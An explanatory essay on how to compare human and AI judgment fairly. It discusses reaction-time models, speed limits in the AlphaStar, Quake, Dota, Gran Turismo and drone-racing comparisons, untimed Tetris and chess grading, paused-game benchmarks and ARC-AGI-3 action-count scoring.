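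People also have to keep to one strategy. A dispatcher who is careful in the first half of a test and hurries in the second has two boundary separations, and a single estimate may describe neither half. Practice and fatigue cause similar problems, so it helps to analyse early and late trials separately.

These problems can go unnoticed because the formulas convert any three suitable numbers into three others, so they always fit perfectly. *Attention Networks in Deaf Youth* applies them to a task in which young people respond to a target and ignore distracting symbols beside it, with about 40 trials per condition. The model assumes a single process, but people may process the target and the distractors separately. Before using the formulas, a researcher should check that the response times have a long tail of slow answers, that errors take about as long as correct answers, and that people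 do not favour one response.

The clerk's decision about December's sales meets almost none of these conditions. She makes it once, by reading notes and comparing several explanations, and she may change her approach halfway through. Timing a thousand clerks would not help, because each would have different knowledge. For work like this, the diffusion model is useful for distinguishing between ability, caution and movement, but not for calculating them.

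### Why the parameters do not carry over to AI

Response times are informative about human decisions because people generally take longer when the evidence is weak or when they want to be careful. An AI model's inference latency, the time it takes to produce an output, also depends on the chips it runs on, the network, the number of other users and the length of the answer. If an evaluator put latencies into the EZ formulas, the results could look plausible, but they would not measure the same things as they do for people.

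For example, if a new chip halves all of a program's response times without changing its answers, the variance of those times falls to a quarter. The drift estimate is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the variance, so it rises by a factor of 1.41, and the estimate of boundary separation falls by the same factor. The program would appear to have better judgment and less caution. A congested network would have the opposite effect by making the times more variable.

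Subtracting network delay doesn't solve this, because computing time also depends on hardware. Counting the program's calculations would remove the effect of hardware, but researchers would still need to show that the program accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary. Some AI models generate more text on harder problems, but that alone doesn't show that they work this way.

### Accuracy at different time limits

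An evaluator can compare the accuracy of people and AI at a given time limit without assuming that they decide in the same way. The evaluator gives people several time limits, assigns questions to the limits at random, and plots accuracy against time. The evaluator has to set the limits, as in the forced-response experiments on movement, because people who choose how long to take usually spend longest on the hardest questions, and their slow answers may then be less accurate than their fast ones.

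*Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time* (2020) describes such a curve with three numbers: an intercept, a rate and a maximum accuracy. In a common version, accuracy stays at chance until the intercept δ, then rises at a rate β toward its maximum:

accuracy at time t = chance + gain × (1 − e^(−β(t − δ)))

The gain is the difference between chance and maximum accuracy. Suppose dispatchers choosing between two tracks have a gain of 46 percentage points, a rate of 2 per second and an intercept of 0.4 seconds. They are right 75% of the time when they have 0.8 seconds and approach 96% when they have several seconds. A program that is right 90% of the time at every limit is more accurate than the dispatchers only when the limit is below about 1.4 seconds.

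If the dispatchers could press a key instead of moving a pointer, and this saved 0.2 seconds on every response, their whole curve would move 0.2 seconds earlier. The program would lose its lead at 1.2 seconds instead of 1.4, but the dispatchers' maximum accuracy would still be 96%, because it depends on how well they choose when they have enough time. The rate at which accuracy rises is harder to interpret, since reading speed and thinking speed both affect it.

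*SATBench* (2022) applies this method to people and neural networks that recognise objects in photographs. Each of the 148 people had to respond at a beep, and an answer counted only if it came close to the beep. Their accuracy rose with the time allowed. The four networks could answer after different amounts of computation, so the researchers plotted their accuracy against the number of arithmetic operations instead of seconds. They compared the steepness of the curves and whether the same categories of object were difficult for both people and networks. The networks that passed on partial results before finishing their computation looked promising as a model of human response times.

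Operations, like tokens, have no fixed conversion to seconds, so such curves cannot show that a network is faster than a person. They can show whether more computation helps a network as more time helps people, and whose maximum accuracy is higher. If the claim is about performance in real time, the evaluator should use seconds for both sides and state the hardware. The evaluator should also report how many answers missed the beep. People may miss it more often on hard images, in which case leaving those answers out would make people look more accurate than they were.

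Evaluators can use the same approach for decisions with many options, such as chess moves under different time limits, if they can score the quality of each choice.

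## Limiting an AI system to human speed

An evaluator who has measured how fast people react, point and click can give a program the same limits, and can also hide anything a person could not see at that moment. People can still play as they normally do, so an existing human baseline stays valid. Choosing the limits is hard. In a series of StarCraft II matches, a program acted less often than its human opponent on average but still outpaced professional players in battle.

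### AlphaStar against two professionals

StarCraft II players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight, all in real time. In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. It received a list of units with their positions and health and sent commands as coordinates, instead of using a screen, mouse and keyboard, so it could not misclick. It also received information from the whole map at once, except areas hidden from any player in its position. A person sees one screenful at a time and has to move the view, called the camera, to see the rest.

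DeepMind limited how fast AlphaStar could react and act, and the totals looked fair. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) gives these figures for the second game against Komincz.

| | AlphaStar | Komincz |
|---|---|---|
| Average actions per minute (APM) | 180 | 270 |
| Highest APM over five seconds | 495 | 615 |
| Main activity at the peak | Directing units in battle | Switching between workers and a building |

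Komincz's APM peaked early in the game, when little was happening, as he switched back and forth between two selections without giving either a new order. He may have been warming up his fingers. When Korzekwa added pointless actions while playing against the game's built-in opponent, he raised his rate from 50 to 130 APM and did about as well as before.

Even when human players' bursts of speed are useful, they often involve little precision. Korzekwa describes ten seconds in which Serral, then a top player, averaged 600 actions per minute. About a third of those actions came from repeating one key, which turned a group of larvae into soldiers.

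Korzekwa compared five-second peaks in actions per minute (APM) from 15 games between professionals with those from AlphaStar's five games against Komincz, and judged which peaks occurred in combat. The professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat but usually peaked at 200 to 350 in it. Some of their combat peaks were higher, but these seemed to include repeated clicks or orders to build new units. He could not confirm that any professional had exceeded 400 to 450 APM with combat commands alone. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM for five seconds in combat on 14 occasions, including six above 500, with perfect accuracy and no wasted clicks.

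A whole-game average hides such bursts because they are short. At 495 APM, a player issues about 41 commands in five seconds. Slowing that burst to 300 APM would remove 16 commands and lower the average for a ten-minute game by less than 2 APM, but those 16 commands could decide a battle. Comparing the highest peaks does not help either, because Komincz's higher peak came from commands that hardly mattered.

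Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but he is cautious because he is not an expert player, he decided himself what counted as combat, and his software sometimes placed events a few seconds off, a serious problem with five-second windows. Still, such errors would have to be large to explain the gap between AlphaStar's bursts and the usual human range. The analysis does not establish how good AlphaStar's decisions were, because a program can be faster than its opponent and also choose better.

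### Why the camera match settled little

In January 2019 Komincz won a live game against a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera. The versions that had beaten him earlier could see the whole map, but they had also had twice as much training. Versions with half the training had lost 94% of their games against the fully trained ones. The shorter training alone could therefore explain AlphaStar's loss, so the game doesn't show that its earlier victories depended on seeing the whole map.

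Komincz also found a way to make the program mismanage its units and used it repeatedly. The earlier versions may have had the same flaw, and he might have found it if he had played them more. Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the shorter training mattered most, partly because the program seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map. But one game is not enough to separate these causes. A proper test would train two versions equally, one with the camera and one without, and have each play many games against people who had never played either.

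### The stricter limits of the published version

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) tested a later version of AlphaStar under tighter rules, which Wünsch, a co-author, helped set.

| Human limit | Rule for AlphaStar | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of action | At most 22 actions in any five seconds | Every action can be exact and useful |
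| View | Must move a camera, which uses up an action | Receives lists of units instead of an image, and can select units anywhere |
| Reaction | About 110 ms from observation to action | The program chooses when to look next, on average 370 ms later |
| Aim | Targets lie on a grid of 256 by 256 points | More accurate than people outside the camera view, less accurate inside it |

An unexpected event can occur at any moment between two observations, so on average at least 185 milliseconds pass before the program's next observation. Adding the 110 milliseconds gives an average reaction time of at least 295 milliseconds, longer than most people take to react to a simple signal.

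The cap of 264 actions a minute is harder to convert to the game's own count of actions per minute (APM). According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), one action can include a selection, a command and a target, and the game can count it as up to three. The cap therefore corresponds to between 264 and about 792 APM. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that additional limits over longer periods kept the average rate reasonable.

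AlphaStar anonymously played 30 rated games with each of the three "races", or playable factions, on StarCraft II's European server. It won 25 games as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg. Vinyals and colleagues estimate that it ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players. They also compared its effective actions per minute, a count meant to leave out redundant commands, with those of human players.

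| Race | Average: AlphaStar / people | 99.9th percentile: AlphaStar / people | Maximum: AlphaStar / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 / 174 | 487 / 671 | 571 / 873 |
| Protoss | 187 / 165 | 503 / 739 | 587 / 1,814 |
| Zerg | 211 / 205 | 655 / 1,259 | 823 / 4,166 |

The human maximum of 4,166 actions per minute (APM) partly measures how fast a keyboard repeats, so AlphaStar's lower peaks are weaker evidence than they seem. That rate is 69 actions a second, which nobody could achieve by pressing keys separately. Zerg players create many soldiers at once, and holding down a key would produce such a figure. Korzekwa found better evidence in some games from accounts that players suspected of being AlphaStar, where the peaks reached only 380 APM and occurred outside combat.

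The result is evidence that AlphaStar could play at a very high level without the bursts of 2018, but not that it was better than the best players. Its opponents also had little chance to learn its weaknesses, and Vinyals and colleagues note that their test did not directly measure how well it would perform in repeated play. Komincz said he could still spot some of those weaknesses.

Vinyals and colleagues also varied the limit on actions. They used a simpler setting, with one map, one race and shorter training, and gave each version of the program an Elo rating based on 11,000 games against a set of test programs. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often each will win. The last column below applies the standard formula for this prediction.

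| Limit | Actions in five seconds | Elo rating | Expected wins against the normal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of normal | 2.2 | 1,145 | 9% |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 | 33% |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 | 49% |
| Normal | 22 | 1,540 | 50% |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 | 32% |
| No limit | – | 1,392 | 30% |

Halving the number of actions made almost no difference to AlphaStar's performance, so in this setting its strength did not depend on acting as fast as the rules allowed. Versions that could act faster did worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that these versions may have spent their training refining small manoeuvres instead of learning varied strategies. With longer training they might have caught up. The opponents were also programs, and people might have coped less well with very fast attacks.

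A separate comparison tested the camera's effect on versions that had only learned to imitate human games. Against the strongest built-in opponent they faced, these versions won 96% of games with the full view and 87% when they had to use a camera. This is better evidence about the camera than Komincz's single win, although the built-in opponent is far weaker than a professional.

### Testing reaction and aim separately

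In *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues studied both reaction time and aim. Their programs played a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena in which teams of two try to capture each other's flag. Hitting opponents with a laser sends them back to base. The programs took the screen's pixels as input and hit with 80% of their shots, compared with 48% for people.

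The researchers first lowered the programs' accuracy to about the human level without retraining them. The programs won less often, but still more often than people did. In a separate experiment, the researchers added a reaction delay of 267 milliseconds and trained the programs further with it. Two professional game testers, who had practised looking for weaknesses, won 25% of games against the original programs and 30% against the delayed ones. A strong human player paired with a delayed program won only 21% of games against two delayed programs.

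People tagged opponents slightly more often than the delayed programs did, but the programs picked up and captured more flags. The programs' remaining advantage therefore probably came from where they went and when. This is one of the clearest cases of a program keeping its lead after losing much of its speed advantage, although the comparison of 25% with 30% is based on only two testers.

The evidence about OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2 as a team of five, is weaker. In 2018 OpenAI raised the program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds and reported no sign of a change in its play, which the company attributed to the program relying more on teamwork than on reflexes. OpenAI observed this during development and did not publish a comparison of the two versions against the same opponents.

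A delay of 200 milliseconds did not make the program's reactions human, because people take about that long to react to a simple signal but longer to recognise a particular spell, choose a response and reach the right enemy. Canaan and colleagues cite the AI researcher Mike Cook, who pointed out that the program still interrupted spells and combined attacks in ways that seemed impossible for people. It also received exact figures for the health and attack strength of every visible unit, whereas a person has to click on units one at a time to see them, and it could select an ability and its target directly.

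OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) reports that OG's captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, complained afterwards that the machine could "out-reflex you over and over". The program then won 99.4% of its competitive games against the public, but Canaan and colleagues note that one human team beat it ten times in a row. This streak suggests that its decisions had weaknesses that its high win rate didn't reflect.

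*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, a program that plays a racing game and normally responds within about 23 to 30 milliseconds. The researchers retrained it with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds to drive alone on one track, and all three versions still set faster lap times than any human. The program therefore did not need its usual fast reactions to beat people at this task.

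The experiment isolates reaction time but leaves the program with other advantages, since it still knew its exact position and speed and had a precise map of the track. A car at 200 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres in a quarter of a second, but on an empty track a program can learn to predict where the car will be by then. Other drivers are harder to predict. When Sophy's team raced four top human drivers in July 2021, it lost by 86 points to 70, even though the program was already faster in solo time trials. After the researchers improved the program, its team won the October rematch by 104 points to 52.

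### A race between real drones

In physical contests, the human and the AI system use the same kind of machine but sense and control it differently. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues had their program, Swift, race three champion pilots through a course of gates. Both sides flew the same type of drone, so neither had a stronger motor or a lighter frame. Swift won 15 of 25 races, and its best time was about half a second faster than the best human time.

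The pilots watched video from the drone in a headset and steered with their thumbs. Swift used a camera and motion sensors on the drone and sent its commands directly to the flight controls. It took about 40 milliseconds to respond, compared with an average of 220 milliseconds for expert pilots. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 0.8 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.4 metres in 220. But Swift had the disadvantage of a slower camera, which supplied 30 images a second, compared with 120 for the pilots' video.

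Swift left the starting block 120 milliseconds earlier than the human pilots on average. That is much less than the half second by which its best race time beat theirs, but its quicker reactions could also have helped at every turn. Most of its ten defeats involved a crash into a gate or the other drone, and it was slower in only two. The races show that a program can beat champions with sensors that fit on the drone, but not whether Swift chose a better path or could just follow a riskier one, because nobody slowed its reactions to the human pilots' 220 milliseconds. Retraining it with that delay, as Wurman and colleagues did with Sophy, would help answer this.

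### Why the program has to train under the limit

Suppose the railway program from the earlier example has learned to throw each switch 50 milliseconds before the train arrives, because waiting that long has never lowered its score. An evaluator now delays its commands by 250 milliseconds. Every command arrives too late and the program scores zero, although it still picks the right track for 90 trains out of 100. The zero reflects timing that the program learned without the delay. If it trains with the delay, it can learn to throw the switches earlier and may score 90 again. People never face this problem in a comparison, because they have always practised with the delays of their own eyes and hands.

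A program's loss under a limit it did not train with is hard to interpret, because the program might have won after retraining. A win is easier to interpret, since training under the limit would probably have made the program even stronger. The capture the flag result with reduced accuracy is therefore informative, even though the programs did not train with that handicap. Outside evaluators usually can't retrain a company's model, so they should not treat a loss under an unfamiliar handicap as evidence of poor judgment.

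The retraining also has to be long enough. The camera version of AlphaStar trained under its new limit, but for half as long as the versions people compared it with. Comparing two versions at several points in training would show whether the restricted one had stopped improving or was still catching up.

However, retraining produces a different program, whose decisions may be better or worse than the original's. In the experiment on action limits, AlphaStar seems to have learned better strategies when it could not rely on speed. The slowed version's results are evidence about its own judgment, but the original may have won mainly by being fast.

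### Human limits or lower ones

Matching an AI system's speed exactly to that of humans requires measuring human speed exactly, and Korzekwa's analysis shows how hard that can be. Based on his figures, one evaluator could justify capping AlphaStar at 350 actions per minute in combat, and another could justify 450. If AlphaStar won under the higher cap and lost under the lower one, the evaluators would disagree about whether it had better judgment than human players.

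A deliberately low limit avoids most of that argument. The lowest peak rate during combat that Korzekwa found for a winning professional was 215 actions per minute. If a program won under a cap of 200, critics could hardly attribute the win to its speed. Korzekwa reports that some observers of the first matches, particularly StarCraft fans, said they would be impressed only by a program that won while acting more slowly than people.

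The limit has to restrict every aspect of speed and accuracy that matters. A program that acts 200 times a minute with perfect aim may still have an advantage over someone who acts 300 times and misses often. A long delay, perhaps half a second, handicaps several abilities at once, because precise clicks are less useful if the battle has changed by the time they take effect. But Sophy's laps suggest that such a delay has little effect on a program that can predict the next half second.

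Low speed limits also make losses hard to interpret, because the evaluator cannot tell whether the program chose badly or was too slow to carry out good choices. AlphaStar's rating fell by 395 points when it could act at only a tenth of its normal rate, about once every two seconds. Many strategies are impossible at that speed, however well a player understands them. Low limits are therefore suitable for showing that a program has better judgment than people, but estimating how much better or worse its judgment is requires limits close to human speed.

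The best approach is often to test several limits, from clearly below human speed to clearly above it, and train the program separately for each. If the program beats people throughout the range, the exact human speed does not matter. If it starts winning only at a limit between 350 and 450 actions per minute, the evaluator should report that the result depends on the exact human speed, which nobody has measured well.

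### The rules for Grok 5

In November 2025 Elon Musk challenged the best human League of Legends team to a 2026 match against Grok 5, a planned model from his company xAI. League of Legends resembles Dota 2, with five players on each side. The South Korean team T1, world champions three years in a row, replied that they were ready (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*). No match seems to have taken place by early December 2026. In August the flagship model was still Grok 4.6, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

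GameRevolution quotes two conditions that Musk set. Grok would have to view the monitor through a camera, seeing no more than a person with 20/20 vision could, and would have "reaction latency and click rate no faster than human". These conditions cover more than the early AlphaStar limits did, but they leave most of the important choices open.

The second condition leaves open which human sets the limit. Sheep Esports took it to mean average human ability, but Musk's wording would also allow the speed of the fastest professional. The condition also omits accuracy, key presses and the period over which clicks are counted. A program could stay within a professional's average click rate but save its clicks for the decisive fight, as AlphaStar did. It could also click exactly where it aimed every time.

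The camera rule has a similar gap. A person with 20/20 vision sees that sharply only near the point they are looking at. A camera with the same sharpness across the whole monitor could read the map in the corner, every health bar and the fight in the middle from a single image, while a player has to look at them in turn. *TLoL*, a developer's 2025 blog post, asks whether Grok would also have to move the game's own camera to see other parts of the map. The conditions don't specify this.

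The same post assumes that Grok would control all five players. Human teammates have separate screens and have to tell each other what they see. One model with five views would not need to, an advantage that a critic of OpenAI Five compared to "telepathy". The organisers would have to decide whether to run five separate copies with communication limited to the speed of speech, how long Grok could train under these limits, and how many games T1 could play against it beforehand.

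Human reaction time may not be the limit that matters for a general-purpose model. *TLoL* describes an attempt to have one, Claude Opus 4.5, play League of Legends through an ordinary computer. The model was too slow to win, so a rule against reacting faster than a person would have made no difference. If Grok 5 lost for the same reason, the match would provide little evidence about its judgment.

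## Taking speed out of the task

Evaluators can remove the clock and the controls for both sides, so that each player only has to choose. A speed limit on the program, by contrast, leaves people under their usual time pressure. Evaluators can pause the game while the player thinks, ask for a decision without making the player carry it out, or count moves instead of seconds. They then don't need an exact figure for human speed, a requirement that made fair limits for AlphaStar hard to set. But choosing well without a clock can take a different skill from playing well under time pressure.

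### Where to put a Tetris piece

In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall one at a time into a grid 10 squares wide and 20 high. The player turns each piece and moves it sideways before it lands. A full row disappears and earns points, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. Clearing four rows at once earns 7.5 times as many points as clearing them one by one, so good players leave a deep gap in the pile and wait for a long piece to fill it.

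In the classic Nintendo version of Tetris, a piece takes 16 seconds to fall at the start of the game and a third of a second at level 29, according to Sibert, Speicher and Gray in *Less is More*. A person can tap a key about twice in a third of a second, and many placements need more taps. Top players long regarded level 29 as the last playable level. They got past it with a new way of drumming their fingers on the controller, and in December 2023 Willis Gibson reached level 157, where the game crashed. Human records in ordinary Tetris can therefore rise because people press buttons faster, even if they put the pieces in the same places as before.

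Most Tetris programs press no buttons. For each piece, the program lists every place where it could land, which gives between 9 and 34 options depending on the shape. It then works out what the pile would look like in each case and calculates a score. Algorta and Şimşek (2019), in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, give a formula that Pierre Dellacherie, a self-declared average player, tuned by trial and error:

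score = −4 × holes − wells − row changes − column changes − landing height + cleared squares

Holes are empty squares with a full square somewhere above them. Wells are narrow gaps with full squares on both sides, and deeper ones count for more. Row and column changes are the number of times a full square borders an empty one. The last term is the number of rows cleared times the number of the piece's squares in them. A placement that clears one row with two of the piece's squares therefore gains 2 points. If it also covers an empty square, it loses 4, and the program will usually choose a different placement.

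The program puts the piece straight into the place with the highest score, which Sibert, Speicher and Gray compare to beaming people in *Star Trek*. This separates choosing where a piece should go from moving it there, so any bad placement by the program is a bad decision. When a person misplaces a piece, she may have chosen badly or pressed a key one time too many.

### Tetris programs and human players

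A program under no time pressure can clear single rows almost indefinitely, long after the pieces would be falling too fast for a person. Sibert, Gray and Lindstedt (2015), in *Tetris™*, made the comparison fairer by stopping every program's game after 506 pieces, the length of the longest game a person had played in their laboratory, and by training some of the programs to maximise points, as they had told the human players to do.

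Programs trained to clear rows soon averaged a little under 100,000 points. Those trained for points scored higher, but less consistently. The best human player averaged 174,000 points, and the next three averaged 93,000, 73,000 and 53,000. The comparison overstates how well the people played, because each person's figure is the average of their four best games, while the programs' figures are averages over 30 games. However, the programs had the advantage of unlimited time for each decision and moved the pieces instantly.

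One person also played with gravity turned off, so that a piece fell only while the player held down a key. That player scored 246,186, or 41% more than the best player's average. Time pressure probably lowers people's scores a lot, but this is one determined player's highest score, so it can't show by how much. A proper test would have the same people play many games with and without gravity.

Researchers can also compare choices without changing the game. Sibert, Gray and Lindstedt compared 370,131 placements by 67 people with where their programs would have put the same piece on the same pile. The best-fitting programs matched the weakest player's choices about 43% of the time and the three strongest players' choices about 65% of the time. The researchers estimate that chance agreement would be around 5%. Stronger players apparently choose more like the programs, although some of the increase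 may come from fewer slips, since a piece that lands one column off counts as a different choice. A disagreement is also not necessarily a human error. For instance, people sometimes slid a piece sideways under an overhang, which the programs could not do.

Giving people and programs the same information was harder than matching the length of their games. People can see the next piece in a box beside the grid, but most programs don't use it. In *Less is More*, Sibert and colleagues trained one program to use only the current piece and another to use both pieces. The first averaged 203,766 points over ten games and the second 132,818. The extra information probably didn't cause the lower score, because the highest total that Algorta and Şimşek list, 480 million rows, came from a program that knew the next piece. Giving a program the same information as a person makes the comparison fair only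 if the program can use it.

Algorta and Şimşek concluded in 2019 that existing programs "fall far short" of what experts can achieve without time pressure. But the best program that saw only the current piece cleared 51 million rows on average. Clearing a row takes two and a half pieces, so a person placing one piece every second would need about four years without a break to match that total, and no expert could demonstrate a higher one. The conclusion makes more sense for games that reward clearing four rows at once, which most of these programs were not built for, but Algorta and Şimşek give no human score to support it there either.

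Programs have improved since then. In 2021, one called StackRabbit reached level 237 on a modified version of the Nintendo game. The claim about untimed experts remains plausible for the programs of 2019, but nobody seems to have tested it on later ones.

### Grading each decision

A final score in Tetris combines hundreds of placements with the luck of which pieces came. Chess researchers can instead grade single decisions, because chess programs, or engines, now play far better than any person. The engine estimates the value of the position after its own best move and after the player's move. If the best move would leave White ahead by the equivalent of 0.40 pawns and her move leaves her ahead by 0.10, she has lost 0.30 pawns, or 30 centipawns. Her average loss over many positions measures her judgment and does not depend on how fast she moves the pieces.

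Losing 30 centipawns hardly matters to someone who is already a queen ahead, so it is often better to convert the engine's values into chances of winning. Players who steer towards simple positions also give themselves easier decisions, so it is better to give people and the AI system the same positions. The engine has to be clearly stronger than everyone it grades. An engine closely related to the AI system being tested may share that system's mistakes and count them as good moves.

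Thinking time affects the quality of chess moves even among the best players. In 2003 Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess program to check grandmasters' games and found more and larger errors in rapid games than in games at the normal, slower pace. In 2012 Jerad Moxley, Anders Ericsson, Neil Charness and Ralf Krampe gave players tactical problems and compared the move each player first preferred with the one they chose after deliberating. The later choice was better on average for both experts and weaker players, on both easy and hard problems. A claim that a program judges positions better than grandmasters is therefore incomplete without the grandmasters' thinking time, and curves of accuracy against thinking time would show whether the result depends on it.

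The same approach could work for Tetris. An evaluator could show experts still pictures of piles from real games and ask them to point to where the next piece should go. A strong program would grade each answer by playing on from the resulting pile with random pieces. It would need to play a great many games per answer because Tetris scores vary so much.

### Games that wait for the model

Pausing is the simplest way to remove time pressure from an existing video game. Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on 1990s games in *VideoGameBench* and found that the situation had often changed by the time a model acted. They added a version that pauses the game until the model responds. The best models of the time completed 0.48% of the live games and 1.6% of the paused set, which contained different games, so slow responses were not their only problem.

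Later benchmarks often pause by default while the model decides. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this in *GameWorld*, which has 170 tasks in 34 browser games, so that scores reflect "decision quality rather than response speed". In April 2026 they still described the best AI agents as far from human ability. By November, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded at 84.1% of these tasks when it used *VISTA* (2026), a harness (software that connects a model to the game and stores what it has seen). When the games kept running, its success rate was 42.9%.

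Repeatedly pausing and resuming a game might disturb its physics. *NitroGen* (2026) tests this by replaying people's recorded button presses from the same starting point, with and without random pauses. The pauses did not cause the replays to drift from the original recording, since both kinds drifted after the same length of time, about one minute in games with continuous controls and three minutes in the others.

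In *AutoPILOT*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest account of how a running clock hurts a current model's performance. Their benchmark has 120 browser games, each playable live or paused. In a third of them, a player who does nothing soon loses. They tested GPT-6.1 Sol with VISTA, which sends one action each time the model responds, and with their own harness, AutoPILOT. AutoPILOT lets the model write a short program that reads the screen and keeps playing, at about 0.4 seconds per step, until it has to call the model again.

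| Harness | All games, paused | All games, live | Games that punish waiting, paused | Games that punish waiting, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | 56.1% | 38.3% | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| AutoPILOT | 73.1% | 68.6% | 73.3% | 62.5% |

With VISTA, the model looks almost incapable of playing the games that punish waiting when they run live, but it can win more than half of them when they pause for it. AutoPILOT recovers most of the loss without a faster model. But the model also does better with AutoPILOT than with VISTA in the paused games, where speed should not matter. Each attempt ends after 100 responses from the model, which limits VISTA to 100 moves, while a single response in AutoPILOT can produce many. Pausing removed the time limit but kept VISTA's limit on moves, which may have stopped the model from carrying out plans it had already worked out.

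If a model is scored on a paused game, people should be too, because a slower game can also help them a great deal, as it did the Seaquest players with special tools. An evaluator can also add time back in controlled amounts. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) has a mode in which the game advances by each model's typical response time after every decision, and an evaluator could use a person's measured response time instead.

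### Counting actions instead of seconds

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, uses puzzle games in which nothing moves until the player acts, so players don't need to be fast. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players have at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell, and they must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the designers chose turn-based games because they wanted the difficulty to come from reasoning, not perception.

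The score depends on how many actions a player needs to finish each level on first seeing the game. Thinking, writing notes and using other software do not count. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, and the formula is:

level score = (human baseline ÷ actions used)²

A model that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A model can earn slightly more than 100% on a level but not on a whole game, and later levels count for more. The ARC Prize Foundation originally used the second-best person as the baseline but switched to the median player. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the stricter baseline had rewarded luck, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice ruled out the lowest possible action count.

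The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one, not that a typical person finishes them all. In the published results for the 25 demonstration games, which are easier than the private ones, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In one game, 12 of the 14 players failed to finish, while all ten players of another finished it. The baseline for each level also excludes people who got stuck on it, so a model has to match the typical successful player, not the typical player.

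When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. The next table gives later results on the private games. In the standard harness, a model keeps only its own notes from one move to the next. A provider adapter uses the model company's own memory features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning as well.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
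| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By this measure, the best models now learn new puzzle games more efficiently than the typical successful person.

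The two harnesses suit different comparisons, and reporters have mixed them up. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% on the adapter with an earlier model's 7.8% on the standard harness (GPT-5.6 Sol). The adapter seems better for comparing models with people, because a person remembers what she was thinking a minute ago and does not have to reconstruct it from notes before every move. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because all of them get the same software.

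### How the untimed task differs

Zhao and colleagues remark that pausing the clock "changes the task", and Tetris is an example. Because the pieces speed up, every human game ends fairly soon, and good players try to clear four rows at a time while they can. Sibert and colleagues report that programs trained on games of human length adopted the same strategy, but programs trained without a limit cleared single rows for as long as possible. Both strategies were sound, because the best strategy depends on how long the game will last. Pausing can also change which single move is best. In a live shooting game, a sensible player keeps some distance from the enemy because she will need time to react. If the game stops before every shot, that caution only loses her points. An evaluator who grades her live decisions by the standards of the paused game would therefore mark her down for good judgment.

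Experts may also lack practice at the untimed version. They learned with a clock, and their habits of where to look and when to stop thinking suit a fast game. Programs can have the same difficulty in an extreme form. The Tetris program that had trained with a view of the next piece averaged 132,818 points when it could see that piece and 220 when it could not. People adapt far better than that, but an hour of practice before the test would still be wise, and the evaluator should check that their scores have stopped rising. Fatigue also limits how long players can take, since a game of 506 pieces at 30 seconds per piece lasts more than four hours.

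Counting actions creates a bias against people who explore by trying things. Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions. A woman presses keys 15 times in ten seconds to see what they do, then finishes the level in another 15 actions. She scores 44% for her 30 actions. A program that studies the first image for ten minutes and finishes in 20 actions scores 100%, although both may understand the level equally well. Pressing keys was a reasonable way for her to learn because it took almost no time or effort, just as Tetris players sometimes turn a piece to see how it fits. In ARC-AGI-3, the testers paid a bonus for each game solved, but not for using fewer actions. Some of Astra's lead may therefore reflect how freely people press keys when they have no reason to limit their actions. The measure suits tasks in which every action is costly or dangerous, such as experiments with expensive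 materials.

People in the ARC-AGI-3 tests also faced some time pressure. The testers asked them to stop after 20 minutes on a game and made them stop after 30, within a 90-minute session. Few seem to have run out of time, since the median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes and the median successful one 8.1. But people earned a bonus for each game they solved, so it made sense to give up early on a hard one and try the next. A comparison of judgment without time limits should pay people to persist.

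The models had no such clock and could use far more computation than a person can do by thinking. ARC Prize reports that Astra's run with the adapter cost $18,817. That is about $342 for each of the 55 private games in the set, compared with the fee of about $13 per attempt that human testers received before bonuses. In another harness, where Astra could run its own code, it wrote software for particular games, including a maze solver and a program that predicted the movements of patrolling guards. It could then test moves in its own copy of the game without using up actions. ARC Prize notes that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

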